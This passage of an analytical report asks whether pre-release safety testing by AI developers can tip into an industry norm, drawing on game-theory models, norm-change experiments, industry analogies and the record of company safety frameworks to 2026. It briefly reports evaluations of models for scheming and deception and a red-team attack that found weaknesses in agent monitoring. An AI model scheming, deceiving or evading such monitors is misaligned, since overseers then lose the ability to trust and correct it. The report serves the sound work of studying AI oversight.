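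Their worked example has three airlines, and a bomb costs an airline 1,000. Screening costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3. Airline 3 is the main danger to the others because it is three times as likely as they are to pass on a bomb. While nobody screens, screening is worth only 63 to each of the first two airlines and 162 to airline 3, which is less than it costs them, so nobody starts. If an authority makes airline 3 screen, the value of screening to the other two rises to 90, which is more than the 85 it costs, so they screen too. All three are then better off, because airlines 1 and 2 each pay 85 instead of facing an expected loss of 433, and airline 3 pays 200 instead of facing an expected loss of 352.

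Under their assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the companies that impose the most risk on others. They also claim that this group is always the cheapest to subsidise, but this is doubtful because the proof shows only that the cheapest group has no unnecessary members. If the costs in the example were 75 for airlines 1 and 2 and 190 for airline 3, a subsidy of 28 to airline 3 would tip the others, but subsidies of 12 each to airlines 1 and 2 would tip airline 3 for a total of 24. So a campaign to tip an industry should consider how much it would cost to persuade each company as well as how much influence the company has.

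In a ten-player example from Heal and Kunreuther's later paper, player 1 needs one other adopter before switching, player 2 needs two, and so on up to player 10. If player 5 goes first, players 1 to 4 follow and the cascade stops, because player 6 needs six adopters and sees five. Only player 10 can start a cascade that reaches everyone, so the most influential player is the one with the most to lose from switching. If developers had thresholds like these, persuading another one that was already keen to test would achieve little.

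Neither paper is about AI, and the analogy holds only in part. As with the airlines, a careful developer suffers if a rival's untested model causes a disaster and governments respond by restricting the whole industry. But Heal and Kunreuther also describe two kinds of protection that cannot tip. One is protection that works completely whatever others do, such as a perfect vaccine, which becomes less valuable to each person as more people get it. The other is research whose results leak to competitors, because a company that can learn from others has less reason to pay for its own. Developers publish a good deal about their tests, so some of the benefit of testing leaks in this way. In the formula above, the shared risk of disaster works like d and the leaked knowledge adds to f. Which is larger is an empirical question that can't be settled with the airline model.

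### Models of AI races

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much to skimp on precautions to go faster. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. More teams and more hostility between them increase the danger, and, surprisingly, better information about how far along everyone is can increase it too. The model is now mainly of historical interest. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, calls it foundational but objects that it leaves out timing and changes in quality. The model also explains little about critical mass, since teams choose their level of precaution, not whether to join others who take precautions.

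Later models let companies make promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, models two developers racing for a large prize over many rounds. Precautions take money and time. A developer that skips them moves faster by a factor of s, which here means speed rather than lost sales, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. When skipping precautions makes a developer 50 percent faster, unsafe development is best for both if the risk of disaster is below 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both would be better off developing safely, but unsafe development still tends to prevail. Above 78 percent, safe development prevails without intervention.

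The middle range contains two different problems. If we ignore the small earnings from each round, the payoffs imply that a developer gains by cheating on a safe rival as long as the risk is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent in this case. From 33 to 67 percent, the race is therefore a true dilemma. Above 67 percent, a developer prefers to be safe if its rival is safe and unsafe if its rival is unsafe, so the race can tip. The greater danger helps here because it makes a disaster likely enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

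Han and colleagues add a strategy that commits to safety, keeps its word only if the other side commits too, and punishes a partner that cheats by slowing it down. When punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher, this strategy does well in much of the middle range, where unsafe development would otherwise spread. When it isn't, developers that pledge safety and then ignore the pledge survive in the population. This is a weakness because no AI company has an obvious way to slow a rival down, and the model also assumes that cheating is detected. Another problem is that the model measures social good by adding up the racers' own payoffs, and the only loss it counts from a disaster is the risk-taker's prize, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can come out as acceptable. Including harm to bystanders would favor safety over a much wider range.

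*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to describing the decision to hold a model back. Two firms each have a new AI system. Each firm can release its system now, or test it now and decide in the next period whether to release it. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. The first firm to release a safe system keeps more than half of the market after the other releases its own. The systems may share flaws, because developers build them in similar ways.

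One model can produce a dilemma, a coordination problem or neither, depending on how much of the market the first mover keeps. Suppose that tests catch every unsafe system, that each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and that a catastrophe costs the firm as much as a safe system earns in one period. Suppose also that the two systems' risks have a correlation of 0.5 and that both periods count equally. Under these assumptions, releasing immediately loses money on average. If the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, each firm waits whatever the other does. If it keeps 85 percent, each releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had waited. At 70 percent, each firm wants to do what the other does, so both may wait or both may release early. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".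 A credible promise to wait could lead both firms to wait at 70 percent, but not at 85 percent, because each would still release early if the other waited.

The opposite can happen when tests are poor and the systems are very similar. One firm's release then shows the other whether its own system is safe, so each would like the other to go first. Sometimes neither releases, even though they would earn more in total if they did. This delay is less reassuring for safety than it sounds, because each firm is waiting for the other to test its system on the public.

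In this model a firm tests by waiting, so testing requires nothing but time and a firm can't do it badly on purpose. The model also assumes that an unsafe release causes a catastrophe at once and that everyone can see which system caused it, whereas real harm from a chatbot might take years to trace. The model is therefore more useful for studying how long firms delay a release than how well they test.

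Qi also studies delay, with two firms that can release at any moment. Both release earlier than would be best for society, and additional competitors make this worse. Promises to wait can hold if rivals can observe them and detect a breach. A minimum quality standard also works. A compulsory waiting period backfires, because a firm that must freeze its model during the wait announces it earlier, in a worse state. The weak point of Qi's analysis is its assumption that a better model is always safer. With dangerous capabilities, a better model is often less safe, since one that is better at biology is more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

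### The race to the top

All these models treat safety as mostly a commercial disadvantage. People who believe in a race to the top dispute that. In the strongest version of their argument, four groups reward a developer that tests. Business customers don't want a supplier whose product leaks their data or gets them sued. Researchers are scarce, and many would rather work for a careful employer. Insurers can charge less for a tested model, or refuse to cover an untested one. Regulators tend to treat good existing practice as the standard, so a company that tests early helps shape the rules and is ready to comply with them.

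The argument depends on these rewards growing as more companies test, even if none is large enough to cover the cost of testing by itself. Customers can insist on tested models much more easily when four suppliers have them than when only one does. Early testers also make testing cheaper for the rest by training staff, publishing methods and keeping outside evaluators in business.

Small changes of this kind can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem. With f = 4, no number of testing rivals was enough to make testing worthwhile. If customers and insurers raise b from 2 to 4, four testing rivals are enough. If b stays at 2 but the cost of testing falls steadily from 3, when no rival tests, to 1.5, when all do, five are enough. So even if developers face a dilemma today, that doesn't rule out a race to the top, because the payoffs could change, and the first testers might help to change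 them.

The more serious objection is that buyers can't easily see how good the tests are. Schelling notes that some choices are visible, some can be shown or hidden, and some can't be revealed even by someone who wants to reveal them. Customers, like rivals, can read a company's safety framework but see little of its testing. Han and colleagues note that vaccine developers profit only after an authority has checked the evidence, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually just release its product. Even specialists get little help from independent checks. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was tiny and consisted of research papers, not release tests, but buyers of AI models are unlikely to be better informed than the researchers.

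If buyers can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one, both earn the same rewards. Suppose a superficial test costs 1, causes no delay, and earns the same b and d as a thorough one. Even with f = 4, every developer then gains by running it, whatever the others do. A thorough test costs 2 more, plus the lost sales, and brings in nothing extra. All six companies would test superficially, and an observer who counted them might report a successful race to the top. In hockey, one of Green's teammates announced after the injury that he would wear a helmet from then on, and Schelling remarks that television viewers in Boston knew he didn't. Those viewers could see whether he wore one, which made his claim easier to check than a developer's claim to have tested thoroughly.

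The objection applies most strongly to customers and less to employees, insurers and regulators. Employees see the testing from the inside and can leave or speak out. An insurer can make an inspection a condition of cover, and a regulator can demand the results. The race to the top therefore depends less on how much people care about safety than on whether someone who can inspect the testing does so and tells the others what they found. Outside evaluators are the obvious candidates, but they depend on the companies for access.

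Superficial testing might still lead to thorough testing. Schelling shows that a half-measure can move a group from a bad outcome to a good one. People adopt the half-measure because it is better than doing nothing, and once enough of them have, the full measure becomes the better choice and replaces it. AI developers would take that last step only if they earned more from thorough testing than from superficial testing once most of their rivals did one or the other, and they can't earn more from it if nobody outside the company can tell the two apart.

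## What experiments and company studies show about critical mass

Laboratory experiments are a good place to look for critical mass because the experimenter sets the payoffs, but the results depend on what those payoffs reward. In the best-known experiments, people earned money by matching each other. This shows that a convention can tip, which is a weaker result than showing that a costly practice such as safety testing can.

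### The effect of a second adopter

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the theory of complex contagion with 1,528 people in online health communities. Each person had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour that could spread was registering for a health forum that outsiders couldn't access. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. In six of the twelve networks, a person's buddies tended to be buddies of each other, and in the other six the ties were random.

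On average, 54 percent of people registered in the clustered networks and 38 percent in the random ones, and the forum spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register, and a third added a little more. Fewer than 15 percent of those who joined after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with 40 percent of those who joined after three. This may be because several adopters are more convincing than one, but people who joined late also found more content on the forum, since members wrote most of it.

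The difference between the networks matters little for developers that all watch each other, and the effect of the second invitation is more relevant. But the article mentions no payment for registering, and registering was easy, so the experiment did not test behaviour that takes much effort or money. Centola expected people to need more reinforcement before starting a diet or getting a vaccination. Some people joined after a single invitation, so the experiment supports a gradual effect of reinforcement better than a sharp threshold.

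### Where the 25 percent comes from

The most often quoted figure for critical mass comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and typed a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began using a different one and kept to it.

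In the five groups where confederates made up 21 percent or less, the old name survived, and on average 6 percent of the real participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent, most participants adopted the new name. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched.

In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the game, each person uses whichever name was most common in about their last 12 encounters, so an individual's threshold is half, not 25 percent. A quarter is enough for the group because each person sees only a small sample of it. When 25 percent of the names in use are the new one, a person's last 12 encounters will still lead them to switch to it about 3 percent of the time, which makes it more common for everyone else. With slightly more than 24 percent of the group committed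 to the new name, this feedback eventually converts the rest.

The critical mass therefore depends on how much people see and remember. In their supplementary materials, Centola and colleagues put it at 40 percent when people remember 100 encounters, because larger samples are less often misleading. It also depends on payoffs, and a minority of less than 10 percent is enough if the new name is worth twice as much as the old one.

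Other studies have produced very different figures. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* gives a range from 3.5 to 40 percent. In the model from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), the critical mass can be very small when people are reluctant to change their views, and it varies with the size of the groups in which they meet. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeated the naming game with language models in place of people. The size of the minority needed to overturn a name depended on the name, and one population abandoned a name it was biased against even with no committed minority. Centola and colleagues themselves warn that 25 percent is not a universal value.

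### Leaving a norm that has become harmful

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether a threshold model can predict change without the experimenters adding a committed minority. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most with 20 members. The students met in random pairs and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. Then the rewards changed for one student after another, until everyone would have earned more if the whole society had switched to green. Anyone who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty, which was higher the more people chose the other colour, so the first students to switch faced the largest penalties.

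Let b be what a student gains from choosing the colour they now prefer, and p the maximum penalty. If a share q of the society has already switched, a student who joins them expects to pay p(1 − 2q) more in penalties than one who stays with blue. Joining pays when b is larger than this, so the critical mass is

q = 0.5 − 0.5b/p

Some students will move earlier because they believe their example will make the change happen sooner. Allowing for this, the model predicted that a society would change if its critical mass was below about 35 percent, and would otherwise stay with blue.

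| Condition | Critical mass | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline plus a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline plus public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline in smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
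| Baseline plus a reward for going first | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline plus faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model predicted the correct outcome for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions and for all ten groups in the naming experiment. This is the best evidence that threshold models can predict outcomes, although it helped a great deal that the experimenters knew b and p because they had chosen them.

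In *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) cite these two experiments as evidence that subgroups of 25 to 35 percent can establish a new norm. But in the student experiment, 35 percent is the highest critical mass that a society could be expected to reach by itself, not the size of a minority that succeeded.

The poll is perhaps the most useful result for anyone who wants to change a norm. It didn't change anyone's pay, but it showed the students that most of the others also wanted to switch. The reward for going first was less effective. It produced a group of early movers in all six societies, but change stalled in three of them because the reward did nothing for the people who would have had to switch next. Most of the early movers, even in societies that changed, would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. When students could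 set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and raised it over time, especially after losing money to a mismatch.

### Group identity

A change that benefits people can still fail to spread if they associate it with an opposing group. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues report an experiment with 805 people in 68 groups around the 2020 American election. Each group started with 12 members, all Democrats or all Republicans. Members were paired, and each earned 200 points if both partners chose the same option and 50 if they didn't. After a group had settled on one option, the experimenters offered about half of its members 350 points for choosing the other, whatever their partner did, while the rest kept their old payoffs.

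Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and others between pictures of a triumphant Biden and Trump. Each of the picture groups settled on its own candidate before the new payoffs arrived. Among members who had no new reward, 76 percent ended up choosing the alternative in the symbol groups, compared with 22 percent in the picture groups. Even among members who stood to earn 350 points, about a third stayed with their own candidate, giving up at least 150 points.

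Companies are presumably less willing than voters to lose money for the sake of a label. But they have identities too, and executives who see thorough testing as a competitor's cause or a political position might resist it longer than they would if they considered only the payoffs.

### Experiments in which cooperation costs money

Unlike these games, public-goods games give players a real temptation to free ride, because each player can keep their money and still benefit from what others contribute. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran such a game with 2,591 villagers in Honduras, who played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. The stakes were high, since a session paid between $3.75 and $11.09 in a region where people earn about $2 a day. Nobody was paid for matching the others.

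Contributions soon separated into a high path and a low one, and players rarely switched afterwards. Switches from high to low were more common than the reverse. When about 60 percent of the players contributed more than average in the first few rounds, cooperation was very likely to last. If a player's partners gave one more lempira in one round, the player gave roughly one more in the next.

This resembles safety testing much more closely than the naming game does, and it suggests that costly cooperation can have something like a critical mass. The 60 percent figure is less certain, because Papamichalis and colleagues estimated it from the data rather than by varying the number of early contributors. The estimate is also across villages, each with about 19 players in several separate groups, so it isn't an estimate of how many committed members would tip a group of five.

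A purely selfish player would contribute nothing in this game, whatever the others did. The usual explanation for contributions is that many people are conditional cooperators, who will pay their share if others do. Berger and colleagues model this as a dislike of inequality. Suppose two people can each pay 4 to produce something worth 3 to each of them. If only one pays, the other ends up 4 ahead. Now suppose each person feels any gap between them, in either direction, as a loss of half its size. Free riding on a partner who pays is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, while paying alongside that partner is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Paying becomes the better choice once a person is at least 75 percent sure that the other will pay too. If the contribution costs 5, the required certainty rises to 90 percent. If people don't mind being ahead, they never pay, however sure they are that the other will.

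The last case is the problem for companies. An AI developer's shareholders don't mind being ahead of a rival that spent more on safety. Its managers and researchers might, and in some companies they have considerable influence, but a company may not behave like a Honduran villager. For developers, a threshold would have to come mostly from customers, governments and shared risks.

Shared risk seems to encourage cooperation in the laboratory. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day experiment in which a higher risk of collective loss led to stronger norms of cooperation, which also held up better when the risk later changed. But smaller disasters may not add to this effect. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* describes an experiment in which groups of six had to reach a joint target to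 avoid a simulated catastrophe. Some groups also faced smaller disasters along the way, which they could have prevented by contributing enough. Many of them failed to do so, and the groups facing these extra disasters reached the final target no more often than those facing only the catastrophe. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings may therefore produce less cooperation than people hope.

### How practices spread among companies

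Companies copy each other, at least when a practice benefits them. *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) studied how large American companies adopted two defences during a wave of hostile takeovers. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a raider acquires too large a stake, making the takeover much more expensive. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover. Poison pills spread quickly, and companies tended to adopt one when they shared a director with a company that already had one. Golden parachutes spread more slowly, and mainly among companies in the same area.

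Davis and Greve attribute the difference in speed partly to legitimacy. Directors could defend a poison pill as protecting the company, whereas a golden parachute looked like a favour to its managers. How fast a practice spreads can therefore depend on who has to justify it and to whom. But copying was probably not the only cause, because the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the poison pill in November 1985, which made it safer for many companies at once. Neither practice required restraint, since a company that adopted a pill was protecting itself.

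The chemical industry is a closer parallel. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the industry's American trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety standards that its members had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. The programme had no outside inspections at the time and no real penalties, so a company with a poor record could join and improve its reputation while changing little.

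Responsible Care may still have had some benefit. Later work by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again found more pollution at members' plants than at comparable plants elsewhere, but it also found fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, AI developers that adopt testing together might become good at finding faults that embarrass them but do less about dangers that fall mainly on others.

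Adoption itself was not informative about any of this, because the association made the programme a condition of membership. Nearly all of its members therefore "adopted" it without any cascade.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, check that customers aren't buying parts of a dangerous virus. They compare each order with a database of known pathogens, and staff investigate suspicious matches and the customers who placed those orders. Like testing an AI model, this screening takes time and expert labour, can delay a sale, and mainly protects people who aren't paying for it. The industry is also concentrated, so it may be the best available comparison with AI development.

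Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium says its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This voluntary programme shows that a few competitors can adopt a costly safety check together, but they did so mostly through an initial agreement among large companies rather than a long chain of imitation. The consortium has since gained members, yet the share it reports has stayed at around 80 percent. If there is a critical mass in this industry, 80 percent of capacity has apparently not been enough to bring in everyone else. Membership is an imperfect measure of adoption, however, because some companies outside the consortium also screen.

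The remaining companies matter because a malicious customer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Screening quality is also a problem. In a test published in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. The order came from a legitimate biosecurity organisation, which may have made the suppliers less suspicious. Still, the result suggests that a company can have a screening programme and ship the sequences it is meant to stop.

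Governments have tried to reach the remaining companies through their customers. In 2024 the United States announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline. Most of the industry's capacity had belonged to the programme for 15 years, yet the programme's supporters were still looking for a rule to cover the rest.

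### The claim that norms cascade after a third of states adopt

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. Then other governments follow in a cascade, largely because they want to be respectable members of international society. Finally, people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink, who are political scientists, say the cascade rarely begins before a critical mass of about a third of all states has adopted the norm.

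The one-third threshold is a rule of thumb based on a few cases, chiefly the spread of votes for women and the campaign against landmines, and was not derived from a model. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines, and in December more than 120 signed the treaty. It is hard to learn much about a critical mass from norms that succeeded, because nearly every norm that reaches most states passes a third on the way. One would also need to know how many norms reached a third and then stopped.

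Finnemore and Sikkink also say that it matters which states adopt a norm, though people quote this condition less often. Some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For the norm against landmines, these were the countries that made them. This condition applies better to AI than the one-third threshold does. A third of six developers is two, and it makes a large difference whether those two have the most advanced models or the least advanced.

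### What applies to six developers

A critical mass of 25 percent has no clear meaning in a group of six companies, where one company is 17 percent and two are 33. More importantly, a quarter was enough in the naming game because people judged the whole group from a dozen encounters, whereas a developer can follow all five of its rivals. A developer that only wanted to match the majority would wait until three of them had adopted thorough testing. The confederates in the game also had no reason to give up, but a company that is the only one testing thoroughly may lose sales for as long as it continues.

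In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, b was positive because everyone eventually preferred green. If thorough testing costs a developer more than it brings in, apart from any pressure to conform, b is negative and their formula puts the critical mass above half. When the loss is half the maximum penalty for standing out, the critical mass is 75 percent, or four of the five rivals. When the loss is larger than the penalty, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so testing can't tip. Nobody has tested the formula for negative values of b, but it agrees with the earlier payoff comparison for developers.

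The findings about mechanisms carry over best to AI developers. Actors respond to what their peers did last, and a second adopter adds to the influence of the first. Learning that others want the same change also helps, and this should be easier for six companies than for 20 anonymous students. Rewarding one pioneer may achieve little if the next company still has no reason to follow.

Behaviours probably also tip more readily when others can observe them. Global Tipping Points (2023), a large review of tipping points in nature and society, suggests this and cites a study in which making a behaviour observable tripled compliance. Responsible Care and the DNA suppliers fit this pattern, since it was easy to see which companies were members but not how well they performed. If AI developers behave like those companies, some of those that publish safety frameworks will have changed little else.

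## What AI developers have adopted since 2023

Outside testing of AI models began before safety frameworks existed. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which METR examined by agreement with the two companies. In July 2023 seven companies made commitments to the White House that included internal and external testing of their models before release, and by July 2024 nine more had joined them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Developers have therefore not gone through the four levels of adoption in order, so each level has to be recorded separately.

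### Published frameworks

OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have signed since. Each company promised to publish a framework that set out which risks it would consider intolerable. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

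Two smaller companies, Naver in South Korea and the coding start-up Magic, published their frontier safety policies in the summer of 2024. By March 2025, METR had counted seven more, from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia. At least six of the seven appeared in February.

| Date | Frameworks published | Share of the 20 Seoul signatories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | 5% |
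| December 2023 | 2 | 10% |
| May 2024 | 3 | 15% |
| August 2024 | 5 | 25% |
| March 2025 | 12 | 60% |
| December 2025 | 12 | 60% |

The 60 percent figure slightly understates adoption because METR mentions but does not count similar documents from IBM and Samsung. In the other direction, it includes xAI, whose February draft was mostly placeholders, according to modelrepublic, with a fuller version coming six months late. The six signatories with nothing comparable by March 2025 included Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, counted thirteen frameworks by October 2025, so the total depends a little on what counts as a framework.

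The count is less informative for 2026, because a California law has required large developers to publish a framework since January of that year. The count had little room to rise among the leading American companies anyway. The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) all had a framework by March 2025, if we credit SpaceX with the draft from xAI, which it now owns.

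METR found small improvements in the frameworks between March and December 2025, after their number had stopped growing. The number with conditions for halting a deployment rose from eight to nine when xAI added some, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight when Nvidia did. The number that set out when evaluations would take place stayed at nine, because Meta's began to do so and xAI's stopped. Only seven of the twelve companies committed to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. If a test doesn't do this, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

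In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the new version of its safety policy has no capability threshold for hacking, whereas the previous version named the danger but put off setting a threshold. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but its policy no longer ties any safeguards to the result.

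The three earliest adopters, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have adopted somewhat different standards. Even the companies with a threshold for hacking define it differently. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google's threshold depends on how much additional harm the model would cause. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's, and that neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level.

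### Chinese and open-weight developers

None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese, but the list probably understates what Chinese developers have promised. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments that covers red-teaming. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its own framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. However, a joint pledge is much less specific than a company's own policy, and the Shanghai laboratory isn't one of the main commercial developers.

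METR tested DeepSeek models three times in the first half of 2025, the last time together with Alibaba's Qwen models. It lists all three evaluations as having no company involvement, and it needed none because the models were open-weight. Outsiders can test such models as thoroughly as they like without keeping the developer's goodwill, but only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw them. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for any others, and there is less public evidence that it happens in China.

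Developers of open-weight models can also adopt pre-deployment safety testing. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see how far someone else could get by doing the same. METR reviewed the method and published a summary that October. Meta and Nvidia have also released open-weight models and have safety frameworks.

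### Whether companies kept their promises

Most evidence on what developers have adopted comes from their own publications, which limits what an audit can find. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight promises they had made in 2023, using a detailed rubric and the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. These figures measure openness at least as much as conduct, because a company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it also scores zero.

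The best available scores for the Seoul commitments rate the companies' frameworks, not how the companies carried them out. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. If developers had been copying each other's frameworks closely, the highest score would probably be closer to 52 percent.

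The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring the second level, whether companies run the tests. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the index, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies. The July 2025 edition found that three of seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for capabilities that could enable large-scale harm. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or D−.

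The panel relies partly on a questionnaire, whose answers can be quite specific. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its o3 model was tested by the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular. It said it had given them early versions as well as the final candidates for release. But a company that tests without reporting it will still get a poor grade, as in the White House study.

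Some lapses are visible from outside. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took about three weeks to publish a model card, its version of a system card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, then published one in August. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI that summer, after Grok had praised Hitler. In *Ring The Alarm*, Al-Sibai quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and said his objection had nothing to do with competition.

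In the worse cases, a company seems to have broken its own rule. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to modelrepublic, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

OpenAI's dispute was over the wording of its safety framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated High in cybersecurity. The framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the measures in place might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI said that the text was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no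 robust way to measure. Two outside critics who read the text didn't find it ambiguous, but nobody was responsible for settling the question before the release.

These examples come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for violations, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies comply. They do show that a company can publish a framework, run the test, fail it and release the model anyway.

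### Outside testing before September 2026

METR lists twelve evaluations that it carried out in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and September 2026, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list leaves out work by other evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, but it doesn't suggest that the practice was spreading quickly across the industry.

External tests became broader. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside testers examined how long GPT-5 could work independently, whether it schemed or deceived, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could hack before its release in 2025. METR also began to review developers' risk reports and monitoring systems as well as their models. It published assessments of two Anthropic risk reports, one in October 2025 and the other in March 2026. A METR staff member also spent three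 weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

The number of companies involved rose in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. For Google and Meta, this went far beyond anything on METR's earlier list. xAI did not take part, although METR says elsewhere that xAI has given it access to models.

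By July 2026, hardly any leading AI company opposed third-party testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees that third parties should test" AI systems. But company leaders disagreed about how to do it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Elon Musk preferred to let competitors examine each other's models for a week or two before release, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*.

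Google also tried a technical solution to evaluators' reluctance to share their secret test questions and developers' reluctance to share their model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the test in a cryptographically sealed environment that protects both. Google piloted the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*). The pilot showed that the method works, but because the model is small, cheap and far from the frontier, it didn't show that Google would use the method when a release depended on the result.

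### Evaluators inside the companies

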